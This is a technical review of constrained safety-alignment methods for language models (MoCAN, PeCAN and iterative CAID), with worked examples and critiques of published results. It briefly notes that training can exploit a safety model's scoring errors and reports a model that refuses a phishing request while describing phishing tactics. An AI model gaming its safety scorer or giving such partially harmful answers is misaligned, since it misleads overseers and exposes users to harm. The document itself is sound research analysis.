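gain(λ) = A(λ − λ₀) / √(c² + (λ − λ₀)²)

Here λ₀ is the multiplier at which safety stays the same, c reflects the relative spread of the two scores, and A is how far the safest of n responses scores above the mean, on average. The table compares their predictions with this formula at A = 5.95, λ₀ = 0.336 and c = 0.78, values chosen to fit.

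| λ | Gain predicted by Huang and colleagues | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.72 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.39 |

Seven of the eight agree to within about 0.03 points. This agreement is only suggestive, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, and a natural ceiling on safety scores would flatten the curve similarly.

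The step size suggests the opposite. Huang and colleagues report fast convergence with a constant step size of one. But their predictions imply a curvature of about 7.4 between λ = 0.35 and λ = 0.50, and at that curvature a step of one times the slack would overshoot a nearby minimum by more than six times the original error. Either their code scales something that they do not mention in the paper, or they used a larger β for the convergence plot.

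If the best-of-n reading is right, λ could appear stable even with too few responses, because the expected lead of the best of n responses grows very slowly: 2.3 standard deviations for 64 responses, 2.5 for 100, 2.6 for 128 and 3.2 for 1,000. For a margin of 1.2, the fitted formula gives a multiplier of about 0.5 with 64, 100 or 128 responses. For a margin of 5.4, it gives no finite multiplier with 64 responses, about 2.5 with 100, 2.0 with 128 and 1.2 with 1,000. This matches the finding that small samples overstate λ most at large margins, and suggests that 128 responses may still have been too few for the largest margin.

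### Choosing β and the margin

Huang and colleagues point out that the stored scores do not depend on λ, β or the margin, so a developer can explore all three without generating anything new. For a given β, the developer computes the estimated safety gain over a grid of λ values, then reads off the multiplier for any margin. Changing β means recomputing this curve from the same scores. The developer has to generate new responses for a different reference model and new safety scores for a different safety model.

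The parameter β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a one-point gain in combined score offsets a divergence of up to 10, so the penalty is weak if scores commonly differ by several points. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the effective sample size for I responses is about I · exp(−(τ/β)²). With 128 responses, this gives 47 when β equals τ and 2 when β is half of τ. A β well below τ may still produce a good model, but the calculation no longer describes the policy specified by the theory.

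If the scores are on the same scale in both stages, the estimate and training should use the same β, because the right multiplier depends on it. A multiplier estimated with a large β, where the sample is adequate, should not be used to train with a small one. If the developer divides both scores by ten for the estimate, the margin has to be divided by ten too, and training has to use either the rescaled scores or a β ten times as large. Dividing the two scores by different numbers also changes the meaning of λ.

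For the margin, the stored scores give a range. At the lower end is the estimated gain at λ = 0, and any margin below that has no effect. At the upper end is the sample ceiling:

(1/K) Σ_k max_i g_ki − ḡ

For any λ, the estimated gain cannot exceed the gain from always picking the safest sampled response. If the required margin is larger than that, no finite multiplier meets it in that sample.

Huang and colleagues predict that raising λ from 0.50 to 1.25 adds 3.34 points of safety, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds only 0.85. Because λ is also the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the margin rises, a further point of safety lowers the objective about four times as much at λ = 2.00 as at λ = 0.50. A developer may prefer a margin just before the curve of safety against λ flattens, unless the application needs the last fraction of a point.

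### Checks before training

The quickest check for bias is to recompute λ from a quarter, a half and all of the stored responses to each prompt. If λ falls substantially each time the number doubles, the sample is too small for that margin. Small changes are weaker reassurance, because best-of-n estimates change slowly as the sample grows, so the developer should also check the effective sample size for each prompt. Even this measure can make the sample look better than it is, since the responses that would carry most of the weight may be missing from it.

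The developer computes λ from one set of prompts and estimates the slack at that λ on a held-out set, ideally drawn from real users' prompts. A clearly negative slack means that λ is overfitted to the first set or that the two sets contain different kinds of prompts. This test won't detect the bias from having few responses, because both sets share it.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much λ varies with the choice of prompts. The developer redraws K prompts from the stored set with replacement, recomputes λ, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each redraw should keep all the responses to a prompt together. Redrawing responses as well would leave out any given response, including the best one, about 37% of the time and would make the bias worse.

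The interval for λ is wider at large margins. On the predicted curve above, an error of 0.2 points in average safety shifts λ by about 0.03 near λ = 0.4, but by about 0.18 between λ = 1.25 and λ = 2.00. In that upper range, an error in λ changes safety very little and mainly wastes reward. If falling short of the margin would be serious, the developer can raise the margin used in the calculation by 1.6 standard errors of the estimated slack, which guards against an unlucky draw of prompts about 95% of the time.

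When a margin is out of reach, λ keeps increasing and the effective sample size drops towards one in most prompts. Comparing the margin with the sample ceiling reveals the problem before the optimisation starts, but doesn't show whether the margin is beyond the model or only beyond the sample. A falling dual function doesn't settle this either unless the averages are exact. In the example with two responses per prompt, the estimated dual function falls without limit even though a policy with λ = 1.20 meets the requirement exactly. Before giving up on a margin, the developer should sample many more responses to a few dozen prompts and see whether the ceiling rises.

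## Training the model once, and what the tests showed

Once a developer has the multiplier λ⋆, the second stage is an ordinary alignment problem with r + λ⋆g as the reward. Huang and colleagues give two procedures for it: MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualisation), which suits developers who have a reward model and a safety model, and PeCAN, a preference-based version for those who have only annotators' comparisons. Both finish with one DPO run at a fixed multiplier.

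### MoCAN: preference labels from a formula

DPO learns from pairs of responses, with a label for the preferred one. Nobody has compared responses by r + λ⋆g, so MoCAN produces the labels from the scores:

1. Take a prompt and two responses to it, either new samples from the reference model or a pair from an existing dataset.
2. Compute the combined score s = r + λ⋆g of each response.
3. Label y₁ as preferred with probability σ(s(y₁) − s(y₀)), and y₀ otherwise.
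4. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss and the β used to calculate λ⋆.

Huang and colleagues call the labels pseudo-preferences, because a formula generates them and they may not match anybody's actual preference.

In the three-response example from the derivation, where λ⋆ = 1.20, the combined scores are 0.80 for the full answer A, 2.20 for the cautious answer B and 2.41 for the refusal C. Adding the safety term reverses every comparison:

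| Label | Helpfulness only (λ = 0) | Combined score (λ = 1.20) |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 27% | 80% |
| C preferred to B | 27% | 55% |
| C preferred to A | 12% | 83% |

It may seem wasteful to draw the label at random when the scores already show which response is better. But the randomness tells DPO how large the difference is. Let p be the probability that y₁ gets the label, and let m be the gap that the DPO loss compares, β ln(π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π(y₀) / π_ref(y₀)). The average loss on the pair is

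−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when m = s(y₁) − s(y₀). If this holds for every pair, the trained model is exactly π_λ⋆, the policy that solves the constrained problem. If the higher-scoring response were always labelled as preferred, p would be 1 and the loss would keep falling as m grew. In the example, the model would drift towards refusing every time, and average safety would rise by 1.8 instead of the required 0.8. A developer can also use the known value of p in the loss instead of drawing a random label, which gives the same minimum with less noise.

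Huang and colleagues note that the equivalence holds only with enough pairs and a network that can represent any policy. The first condition is hard to meet when scores differ widely. When one response leads by 8 points, the other is labelled as preferred about once in 3,000 draws, and when it leads by 12 points, about once in 160,000. A dataset of some 27,000 pairs, the size used in the experiments, is barely large enough to distinguish these cases, so the gap the model learns depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training. At β = 0.1, matching an 8-point difference would also require changing the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of e^80. A trained network is unlikely to match π_λ⋆ when the scores are this far apart, even if the multiplier is correct.

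Constrained DPO, the earlier method that trains a model at each trial value of λ, also uses pseudo-preferences, but it has to draw them again whenever λ changes, whereas MoCAN draws them once. PPO could replace DPO in the second stage, but Huang and colleagues avoided it because it is often unstable and sensitive to its settings.

### PeCAN: scores from aligned models

PeCAN starts from a dataset in which annotators have compared each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and for safety. The developer first runs ordinary DPO on each set of labels. With one constraint, this gives a helpfulness-only model π_r and a safety-only model π_g. If training has reached its optimum, the DPO formula run backwards recovers the scores:

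r(x, y) = β u_r(x, y) + β ln Z_r(x), where u_r = ln(π_r / π_ref)

g(x, y) = β u_g(x, y) + β ln Z_g(x), where u_g = ln(π_g / π_ref)

The developer can compute u_r and u_g from the models' probabilities, but not the constants Z_r and Z_g. PeCAN works because it doesn't use these constants.

The normalising terms cancel from the pseudo-preferences, as they do in DPO, so the difference in r + λg between two responses is β times the difference in u_r + λu_g.

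The multiplier takes more work, because the constraint compares a response with an average over all prompts. Define d = −E_ref[u_g], which is the KL divergence of the reference model from the safety-only model, KL(π_ref ‖ π_g). The reference model's average safety score is then −βd + β E_x[ln Z_g], and subtracting it and the margin from g gives

h(x, y) = β u_g(x, y) + βd − b + β(ln Z_g(x) − E_x[ln Z_g])

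The last bracket depends only on the prompt. In the dual function it therefore comes out of the logarithm, and its average over prompts is zero. The term ln Z_r also comes out, and since it doesn't involve λ, it has no effect on where the minimum lies. The right multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

E_x ln E_ref exp(u_r + λu_g) + λ(d − b / β)

In the three-response example, exact training on safety alone gives a model with probabilities 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60 for A, B and C. The values of u_g are −1.91, 0.09 and 1.09, each 0.91 below the true safety score. The divergence d is 0.71. With a margin b of 0.8, u_g + d − b is −2, 0 and 1, the same values of h that the true scores give.

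This cancellation depends on stating the requirement as a margin. With a fixed threshold, the average of ln Z_g would remain in the formula, and annotators' comparisons contain no information about it.

The helpfulness-only and safety-only models may also have been trained with different values of β, in which case each log-ratio has to be multiplied by its own model's β. A developer can therefore reuse existing aligned models, provided that they started from the same reference model and that their β values are known. A wrong β puts the scores on the wrong scale. If a safety-only model was trained at β = 0.1 but entered as 0.2, the computed safety differences would be twice their true size, and the trained model would gain only half the required margin.

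### What the two versions need

| | MoCAN | PeCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A reward model and m safety models | Comparisons for helpfulness and for each of m safety criteria |
| Language-model training runs | 1 | m + 2 |
| Stored for each sampled response | m + 1 scores | Log-probabilities under the reference model and m + 1 aligned models |
| New work for a new margin | A new λ and one training run | A new λ and one training run |

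PeCAN is therefore "one-shot" only in its last step. With one constraint, it trains three language models to produce the first result, though the first two can be reused for every later margin.

Instead of using PeCAN, a developer with only preference labels can train score models on those labels and then use MoCAN. With one constraint, this takes three training runs, two for the score models and one for the language model. PeCAN takes the same number, so the choice depends on which route gives more accurate scores.

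### How Huang and colleagues tested the method

The reference model was the version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues had reproduced for Safe RLHF. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Dai and colleagues also used their PKU-SafeRLHF data to train the two score models, the Beaver reward and cost models. Huang and colleagues treated the reward model's score as the true reward and the cost model's score, with its sign flipped, as the true safety score.

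They took their preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 comparisons for training and 3,000 for testing. They trained for three passes over the data, with β = 0.1 for MoCAN and β = 0.1 or 0.025 for PeCAN. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

Huang and colleagues tested only one constraint because they had no suitable dataset for several. The theory covers any number of constraints, but these experiments do not show how well the estimates work when two or more safety requirements compete.

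In the model-based evaluation, each trained model wrote two responses to every distinct test prompt, and the Beaver models scored them. In the second evaluation, GPT-4-turbo compared each model's responses with those of the reference model. The safety prompts came from Dai and colleagues, and the helpfulness prompts came from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions for testing assistants.

### Did the trained models reach their margins?

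Huang and colleagues chose eight margins, calculated a multiplier for each, and trained a model with each multiplier. The table compares the rise in average safety score they predicted before training with the rise they measured afterwards.

| Margin b | λ | Predicted gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
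| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 2.8 | 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 4.2 | 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 4.5 | 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 5.4 | 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within their intervals, one of them at the edge. The other two, at λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, lie just below theirs, so those models were slightly safer than predicted. This is a good result for a calculation that doesn't use the trained model. It is also the most direct evidence that the first stage works, since the predictions span almost seven points and a poor method could easily have missed by one or two.

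But a prediction can fall inside the interval even if the model missed its constraint. Only two models, those with margins of 1.2 and 3.5, have intervals entirely above the margin. For five others, the interval includes the margin, so the data are compatible with both success and a small failure. For the largest margin, 5.4, the interval ends at 5.39, which suggests a slight shortfall. Judging by the middle of each interval, four of the eight models fell short, by at most about 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied", which is fair. A developer who needs to be confident of meeting a margin should set a slightly higher one for training.

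The test is also less strict for large multipliers, because safety changes little with λ there. A considerable overestimate of the largest multipliers, where small samples cause the most trouble, could therefore go unnoticed in the table.

The shape of the predictions suggests that they are in effect averages of the best of 128 responses. If so, the agreement would show that one training run raises average safety about as much as picking the highest-scoring of 128 samples. It would not show that the network had reached π_λ⋆, which may lie much further from the reference model.

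The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which measure uncertainty in the evaluation but not how much results would vary between training runs at the same λ. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reran the one-shot method as a baseline for their iterative version.

The Beaver safety model supplied the scores for calculating λ, helped to label the training pairs, and measured the outcome. The agreement in the table is therefore evidence about the optimisation, but only weak evidence about whether people would find the responses safer. On test data, Dai and colleagues' first-round cost model ranked 74.47% of pairs as the annotators had, so training can exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts for this reason. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as their independent check and reported no human evaluation of the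 trained models.

### Helpfulness against safety

At λ = 0.75, helpfulness and safety scores both rose visibly above the reference model's. Across the eight models, larger values of λ generally gave higher safety and lower helpfulness, as the theory predicts. A developer can therefore use λ to choose a trade-off between the two.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to compare MoCAN with DPO trained on helpfulness alone, DPO trained on safety alone, and the first of the three models that Dai and colleagues produced with Safe RLHF. They plotted each model's win rate for safety against its win rate for helpfulness, both measured relative to the reference model. MoCAN had the highest safety at any given level of helpfulness.

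The comparison favours MoCAN because it sets a series of MoCAN models, at different multipliers, against one released Safe RLHF model, and a series has more chances to pass above a single point. The result is also hard to interpret because the targets differed. Dai and colleagues required an average cost below zero in the first round, whereas Huang and colleagues required various improvements over the reference model.

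The KL penalties also differed, although both groups set β to 0.1. Dai and colleagues split the penalty equally between the reward and the cost, then multiplied the cost by λ. Relative to the reward, their effective penalty was therefore β(1 + λ) / 2, which equals β only when λ = 1 and grows with λ. They also added a supervised-learning term to keep the model close to its instruction data. Any of these choices, rather than the way each method finds λ, could explain a difference between the two models.

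The prompt for the safety comparison could have led the judge to reward helpfulness as well as safety. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-turbo that it was judging safety, but then asked it to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality of the responses" and to give higher scores to responses that followed the instructions better and were more harmless. The prompt then listed harms to consider, so safety surely affected the verdicts too. Huang and colleagues also give confidence intervals only for the model-based evaluation, so it is unclear how much of the lead in win rates is due to chance.

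Even a clear win here would be little evidence for calculating the multiplier λ⋆ beforehand, because anyone could produce the same curve by training models at eight hand-picked weights with the same pseudo-preferences. The curve supports using a combined score with DPO. The case for the calculation depends on the table of predicted and measured gains, because a developer would use the calculation to find which point on the curve meets a given margin.

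Huang and colleagues also print responses to four hostile or harmful prompts. When asked how to write a phishing email, the MoCAN model trained at λ = 2 replied that doing so is illegal, then described how such emails imitate a company's style, link to a fake website and create urgency. This is close to what Dai and colleagues call partial harmfulness, where a model refuses and gives harmful information in the same reply. This model had the highest measured safety gain of the eight, so a model can score well on average and still give a doubtful answer to a particular prompt.

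Some of the other replies contain broken English. The safety-only DPO model began its answer about phishing with a garbled phrase, and the PeCAN model did the same when a user talked about punching a colleague. Both were trained with a weaker KL penalty than MoCAN (β = 0.01 and β = 0.025, respectively). Four prompts are too few to establish a cause, but models are known to lose fluency when training moves them too far from their starting point.

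### Why PeCAN did worse

PeCAN had slightly lower win rates than MoCAN in the GPT-4-turbo evaluation. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first DPO runs. The formula for computing scores from log-ratios is exact only if those runs reach their optimum, and real training stops short of it.

They checked this by measuring calibration on the held-out comparisons, which is how closely the preference probabilities implied by the scores match the annotators' choices. The Beaver models were better calibrated overall than the log-ratios of the helpfulness-only and safety-only models.

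Poor calibration harms PeCAN even when the ranking of responses is correct. If the log-ratios overstate every safety difference by half, a true rise of 0.8 points appears to meet a requirement of 1.2, and the trained model misses its margin by a third. If the log-ratios understate the differences, the model becomes safer than required and loses helpfulness. Errors that vary from response to response can also change which response gets the label.

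This comparison does not show whether log-ratios are a worse source of scores in general, because Dai and colleagues trained the Beaver models separately, and differences in data or training settings could explain some of the gap in calibration. A fair test would require training score models and DPO models on the same preference data. Without such a test, a developer with only preference labels has some reason to prefer score models followed by MoCAN. With either method, the developer should check calibration on held-out labels before calculating λ.

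Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN meets its margins because, they said, it uses no score models. They could have roughly estimated the safety gain by averaging βu_g over the trained model's responses and subtracting the same average for the reference model, since Z_g cancels here as well. Any miscalibration of the safety-only model would affect this estimate, so scores from the Beaver model would have been a useful second measure.

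### The cost claim

Each model took about 15 hours to align on a single A6000, a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Huang and colleagues conclude that their methods take at least 25% less time than earlier ones and run on cheaper hardware. The evidence for this percentage is weak, because they did not run any of the earlier methods.

The figure comes from comparing 15 hours with the 20 hours per run that they attribute to Moskovitz and colleagues. But Moskovitz and colleagues report 8 to 10 hours for an ordinary run on one A100, a faster processor. Only the runs that also searched for the best constraint thresholds took about 20. Moskovitz and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-2, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, compared with Alpaca's 7 billion. The ratio of the two running times therefore can't be used to compare the methods.

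Huang and colleagues had no published running time for Safe RLHF. They assumed it took two to three times the 20 hours, or 40 to 60 hours, because it used PPO on a larger dataset. This estimate does not account for the larger model, so the true figure may be higher. They also found no running time for constrained DPO. The real saving could therefore be much greater or much smaller than 25%.

The design of the methods gives better arguments that MoCAN saves compute. Constrained DPO trains a model for every trial value of λ, so if it needs five values, it uses about five times as much compute as the second stage of MoCAN. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less simple, because Safe RLHF also uses a single training run, adjusting λ as it goes. Much of MoCAN's advantage there probably comes from replacing PPO with DPO, which needs no sampling during training. LoRA reduces the compute further, but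 a developer could use it with an iterative method too.

In the first stage of the experiments above, the reference model had to generate 128,000 responses, and two 7-billion-parameter models had to score each one. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the 15 hours include this work. A developer does it only once for all the margins they try, but each margin still needs its own training run, so the eight models in the table took about 120 hours in total. If PeCAN's two preliminary DPO runs take as long as its final one, its first model takes about 45 hours and each later one 15.

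## Repeating the dual step during training

The multiplier λ⋆ that MoCAN calculates is right for π_λ⋆, the policy that perfect training would produce. Real training may not reach that policy, and a one-shot method cannot then adjust λ.

Zhang and colleagues measure the trained model's slack, adjust λ and train again. They call this CAID (Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization), and describe it as "multi-shot" to distinguish it from the one-shot method. Three of the six authors also worked on the one-shot paper.

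### What the trained model's slack reveals

The one-shot calculation maximises the Lagrangian over all possible policies. CAID maximises it over the policies π_θ that a particular network can represent, where θ stands for the network's weights:

D_p(λ) = max over θ of L(π_θ, λ)

This dual function has no explicit formula, and evaluating it takes a training run. It is still convex, however complicated the network, because at each λ it equals the highest of a set of straight lines.

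The trained model's slack can also be used to decide which way to move λ. Suppose training at λ finds the best weights, and the resulting model has slack u. At another multiplier λ′, the same model's Lagrangian is D_p(λ) + (λ′ − λ)u. Retraining at λ′ could only improve on this, so D_p(λ′) is at least as high. The line with slope u that touches D_p at λ therefore never rises above D_p, which makes u a subgradient. If u is negative, D_p is higher at every smaller multiplier than at λ, so the minimum must be at a larger λ and λ should increase.

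This replaces the reweighting of reference responses with a direct measurement on the trained model's own responses.

### The procedure

CAID works as follows for one constraint:

```
λ = the one-shot multiplier
repeat T times:
    train the model on r + λg, with the usual KL penalty
    sample responses from the trained model and score them for safety
    slack = their average g − the reference model's average g − b
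    λ = max(0, λ − η × slack)
```

The step size η determines how much λ changes for a given slack. When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier and slack, and a single training run uses all the multipliers.

On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues put the multiplier update before the training step and set the initial policy to the reference model. If this order is followed literally, the first update would compare the reference model with itself, so the slack would be −b and λ would rise by ηb before any training. A developer who starts from a carefully calculated multiplier should train first, as above.

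The KL penalty must always use the original reference model, even when each round starts from the previous round's weights. If the developer replaced the reference model with the latest model each time, the exponential factors from the rounds would multiply. Two rounds of perfect training at the same λ would have the same effect as one round with half the β. In the three-response example, two such rounds at λ = 1.20 would raise average safety by 1.18 instead of 0.80.

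A good step size η depends on how steeply safety rises with λ. If one unit of λ adds c points of safety, a step of 1/c corrects a small miss in one round, and a step above 2/c makes the miss grow. The stored scores from the one-shot calculation give an estimate of c. In Huang and colleagues' published predictions, c was about 7.4 for margins near 1 and about 1.1 for margins near 5, so one value of η would not suit both.

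Noise in the measured safety gain limits how closely the procedure can meet the constraint. In the 2024 tests, the 95% intervals extended 0.2 to 0.3 points on either side of the measured gain. Once the slack is within that range, another update mostly responds to chance. Comparing the trained and reference models on the same prompts reduces the noise, because some prompts tend to produce unsafe answers from both.

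CAID outputs a model for every round, and the developer has to pick one. The model that looks best on the prompts used for the updates may do so only by chance, so the final choice needs fresh prompts.

### Score models or preference labels

MoCAID is the version for developers who have a reward model and a safety model. Like MoCAN, it trains on pseudo-preferences. A new λ changes the combined score r + λg, and therefore the labels, but not the separate scores r and g of each response, so relabelling existing pairs takes almost no computation. The main extra work in each round is training the model and generating and scoring new responses.

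PeCAID is for developers who have only preference labels. Like PeCAN, it uses the safety-only model's log-ratio u_g in place of the safety score, so the trained model's slack is

β(E_π[u_g] + d) − b, where d = KL(π_ref ‖ π_g)

In the three-response example, suppose a trained model gives the full answer 25% of the time, the cautious answer 42% and the refusal 33%. Its average u_g is about −0.07 and d is 0.71, so its safety gain is 0.64. Against a margin of 0.8, its slack is −0.16. The true safety scores give the same result.

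Repeating the dual step corrects errors in training but not errors in scoring. If the log-ratios overstate safety differences, PeCAID will miss the true margin just as PeCAN does, however many rounds it runs. MoCAID has the same problem if its safety model is wrong.

### How it differs from updating both together

Safe RLHF also adjusts λ during training, but it does so after each small change to the model, which can cause the overshooting and circling described earlier. Such methods often fail to converge, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason for their own approach.

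CAID lets training finish, or nearly finish, before it changes λ. The two-number problem used earlier to illustrate circling shows why this helps. With the penalty βu²/2 included, the best value of u for a given v is v/β. If u moves all the way there before each update of v, then

v_new = v − αv/β = (1 − α/β)v

For any step size α below β, v shrinks towards zero without changing sign. If α is half of β, v halves with each step.

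CAID returns to the pattern of constrained DPO but improves on it by starting from the one-shot multiplier, continuing from the previous model and keeping λ from going negative. If the starting multiplier is good, a few updates should be enough.

### An example with an imperfect trainer

In the three-response example, the reference model's average safety score is 0.2 and the margin requires 1.0. Suppose training moves the model only 80% of the way from the reference model to π_λ, so that each response has probability 0.2π_ref + 0.8π_λ. At the one-shot multiplier of 1.20, π_λ would reach 1.0, but the trained model reaches only 0.84.

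The table shows what happens if every round has the same 80% limit and η = 1.

| Round | λ | Average safety | Slack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The multiplier settles at about 1.41. At that value the ideal policy would have an average safety score of 1.2, and going 80% of the way there from 0.2 gives exactly 1.0. The final model's objective, reward minus KL penalty, is 0.593, only slightly below the true constrained optimum's 0.596. The model gives the cautious answer 41% of the time instead of 45%, and gives both the full answer and the refusal a little more often.

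A developer who trusted the 80% figure could skip most of the rounds. After the first run reached a margin of 0.64 instead of the required 0.80, they could use the stored scores to recalculate λ for a margin of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0 and set λ directly to 1.41.

Even with feedback, the trained model cannot meet every margin that the ideal policy can. For example, the ideal policy meets a margin of 1.5 at λ = 2.39. With the imperfect trainer, the trained model would gain only 80% of 1.8, or 1.44, even if π_λ always refused. The slack would stay negative, so the multiplier would rise every round.

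The example simplifies real training, where the shortfall is not a fixed fraction and slack measurements are noisy. Most importantly, it assumes the shortfall is permanent, as it might be if the network cannot represent the ideal policy. If the model simply hasn't finished training, the next round will close some of the gap even without a higher multiplier, so the raised multiplier will be too high.

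Suppose instead that each round starts from the previous model and covers 80% of the remaining distance to the new π_λ. Average safety is still 0.84 after the first round, and λ still rises to 1.36, but the second round brings safety to 1.10, above the target. Over the next three rounds, average safety is 1.07, 1.01 and 0.99, and λ eventually returns to 1.20. Stopping after the second round would leave a model safer than required and less helpful than it could be. This is a mild form of the lag in Safe RLHF, and the remedy is to train longer before updating λ.

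### Results with one safety constraint

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods at seven safety margins, from 3 to 9. The table shows each trained model's measured safety gain and its distance from the margin.

| Margin b | Gain, iterative | Miss | Gain, one-shot | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | +0.47 | 0.35 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 3.47 | −0.53 | 1.88 | −2.12 |
| 5 | 5.76 | +0.76 | 2.29 | −2.71 |
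| 6 | 6.15 | +0.15 | 5.23 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 7.14 | +0.14 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 8.73 | +0.73 | 9.29 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 11.42 | +2.42 | 9.57 | +0.57 |

On average, the iterative method missed the required margin by 0.74 points in either direction, and the one-shot method missed it by 1.52. The direction also matters, because a shortfall breaks the requirement while an excess only reduces helpfulness. The iterative models met six of the seven margins, and the one-shot models met two. At a margin of 3, the one-shot model was hardly safer than the reference model.

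The iterative results for margins 3 and 4 are identical. Two separate training runs would almost never agree to two decimal places, so either the same model appears twice or one row is a copying error. Without these two margins, the iterative method misses by 0.84 on average and the one-shot method by 1.17. Iteration still does better, but its advantage is less than half as large as when both margins are included.

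At a margin of 9, the one-shot model came much closer to the target than the iterative model, which overshot by 2.42 points, far more than the measurement noise in the 2024 tests. One more update would have lowered λ, so the procedure evidently stopped before it had settled or used too small a step to correct the excess. The second version of the imperfect trainer also produces overshooting, although these results alone cannot confirm that it explains the excess here.

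Both columns are irregular, although in theory safety should rise smoothly with the margin. The one-shot gain increases by 0.41 between margins 4 and 5, 2.94 between 5 and 6, and 0.28 between 8 and 9. Chance differences between training runs may account for a point or more. Across the seven margins, the iterative method's average advantage is 0.77 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so its size is uncertain. The better evidence for the iterative method is that the one-shot method fell short at every margin from 3 to 7, by more than 2 points at three of them, while the iterative method never fell short by more than 0.53.

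### Why the one-shot method did better in 2024

The one-shot results are much worse here than in the original paper. Huang and colleagues' eight models missed their margins by an average of 0.2 points, measured from the middle of each reported interval. Their model with a margin of 2.8 gained between 2.49 and 3.07 points, but a year later a model with a margin of 3 gained 0.35. The method was nominally the same, so something in the set-up must have changed.

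Training time is the clearest difference. The 2024 runs each took about 15 hours and made about 4,600 updates in batches of 16 pairs. The one-shot runs by Zhang and colleagues took about three and a half hours, going by the running times they give. Faster hardware could explain some of the difference, but a shorter training run would also leave a model closer to the reference model, which could explain shortfalls at the lower margins.

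Undertraining does not explain the whole pattern, because the one-shot models for margins 8 and 9 gained more than required. The multipliers may also have been different. On Huang and colleagues' published curve, a gain of 3 points needs λ ≈ 0.79, and a gain of 0.35 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.39. If the multiplier alone caused the shortfall at a margin of 3, it would have had to be about half its proper value.

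The two studies also covered different ranges. The largest margin in 2024 was 5.4. The best-of-n formula fitted earlier to the 2024 predictions has a ceiling of 5.95 points for 128 responses per prompt, so with the same scores and sample size, margins of 6 and above would have had no finite multiplier. The later models gained as much as 11.42 points. If the safety scores are on the same scale, training can raise a model's score well above that of the safest of 128 reference responses. A multiplier for such a margin then has to come from a larger sample, a different scaling or an optimisation that stopped early, and none of these reliably achieves the target margin. Feedback from the trained model should be most useful at such margins, yet the iterative method's largest miss was at the highest one.

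One training run can come within a few tenths of a point of its margin, as in the 2024 results, or miss it by more than 2 points, as in the 2025 results. A developer can tell which has happened by measuring the trained model's slack, which is already the first step of CAID.

### Helpfulness and other evaluations

Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's gain in helpfulness against its gain in safety, using DPO models trained for only one of the two as baselines. They conclude that iteration improves the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

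Such a comparison has to match the models on safety rather than on margin. At a margin of 3, the one-shot model gained 3.12 fewer points of safety than the iterative model, so it had lost less helpfulness in exchange. The iterative models also had more training, so an improved trade-off could come from the extra training, the updated multipliers or both. Separating these effects would require training a one-shot model for the same total time with λ fixed.

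In theory, updating λ only moves a model along the trade-off curve, so the more direct test of iteration is whether the models end up near their margins.

Zhang and colleagues also used a GPT model to judge responses and tested their models on adversarial prompts. Such independent checks are more important for an iterative method than for a one-shot method, because the safety model's scores also determine each update to λ. If training finds responses that the safety model wrongly rates as safe, λ stops rising too early. A separate judge can expose this problem, but its win rates can't confirm that a margin of, for example, 5 points has been met, because they aren't measured in the safety model's points.

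### Two constraints at once

Zhang and colleagues also ran 14 experiments with two constraints, requiring minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour. Each experiment had its own pair of targets, between 0.10 and 1.20 points. Some pairs were equal, such as 0.20 and 0.20 or 1.00 and 1.00, and others were lopsided, such as 0.30 and 1.20.

Two constraints are harder than one because each multiplier affects both scores. Raising the multiplier on harmlessness by a small amount δ changes average humour by δ · Cov / β, where Cov is the covariance between the two scores among responses to the same prompt. If harmless responses tend to be less funny, the covariance is negative, and raising either multiplier partly undoes the effect of raising the other.

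Suppose that β = 1, both scores have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5. A model meets its humour target exactly but is 0.20 short of its harmlessness target. With η = 1, the first update raises harmlessness to its target but lowers humour by 0.10. The next restores humour but lowers harmlessness by 0.05. The remaining shortfall halves each time, so repeated updates converge, but they take more rounds than they would with a single constraint. Convergence is slower when the two scores conflict more strongly.

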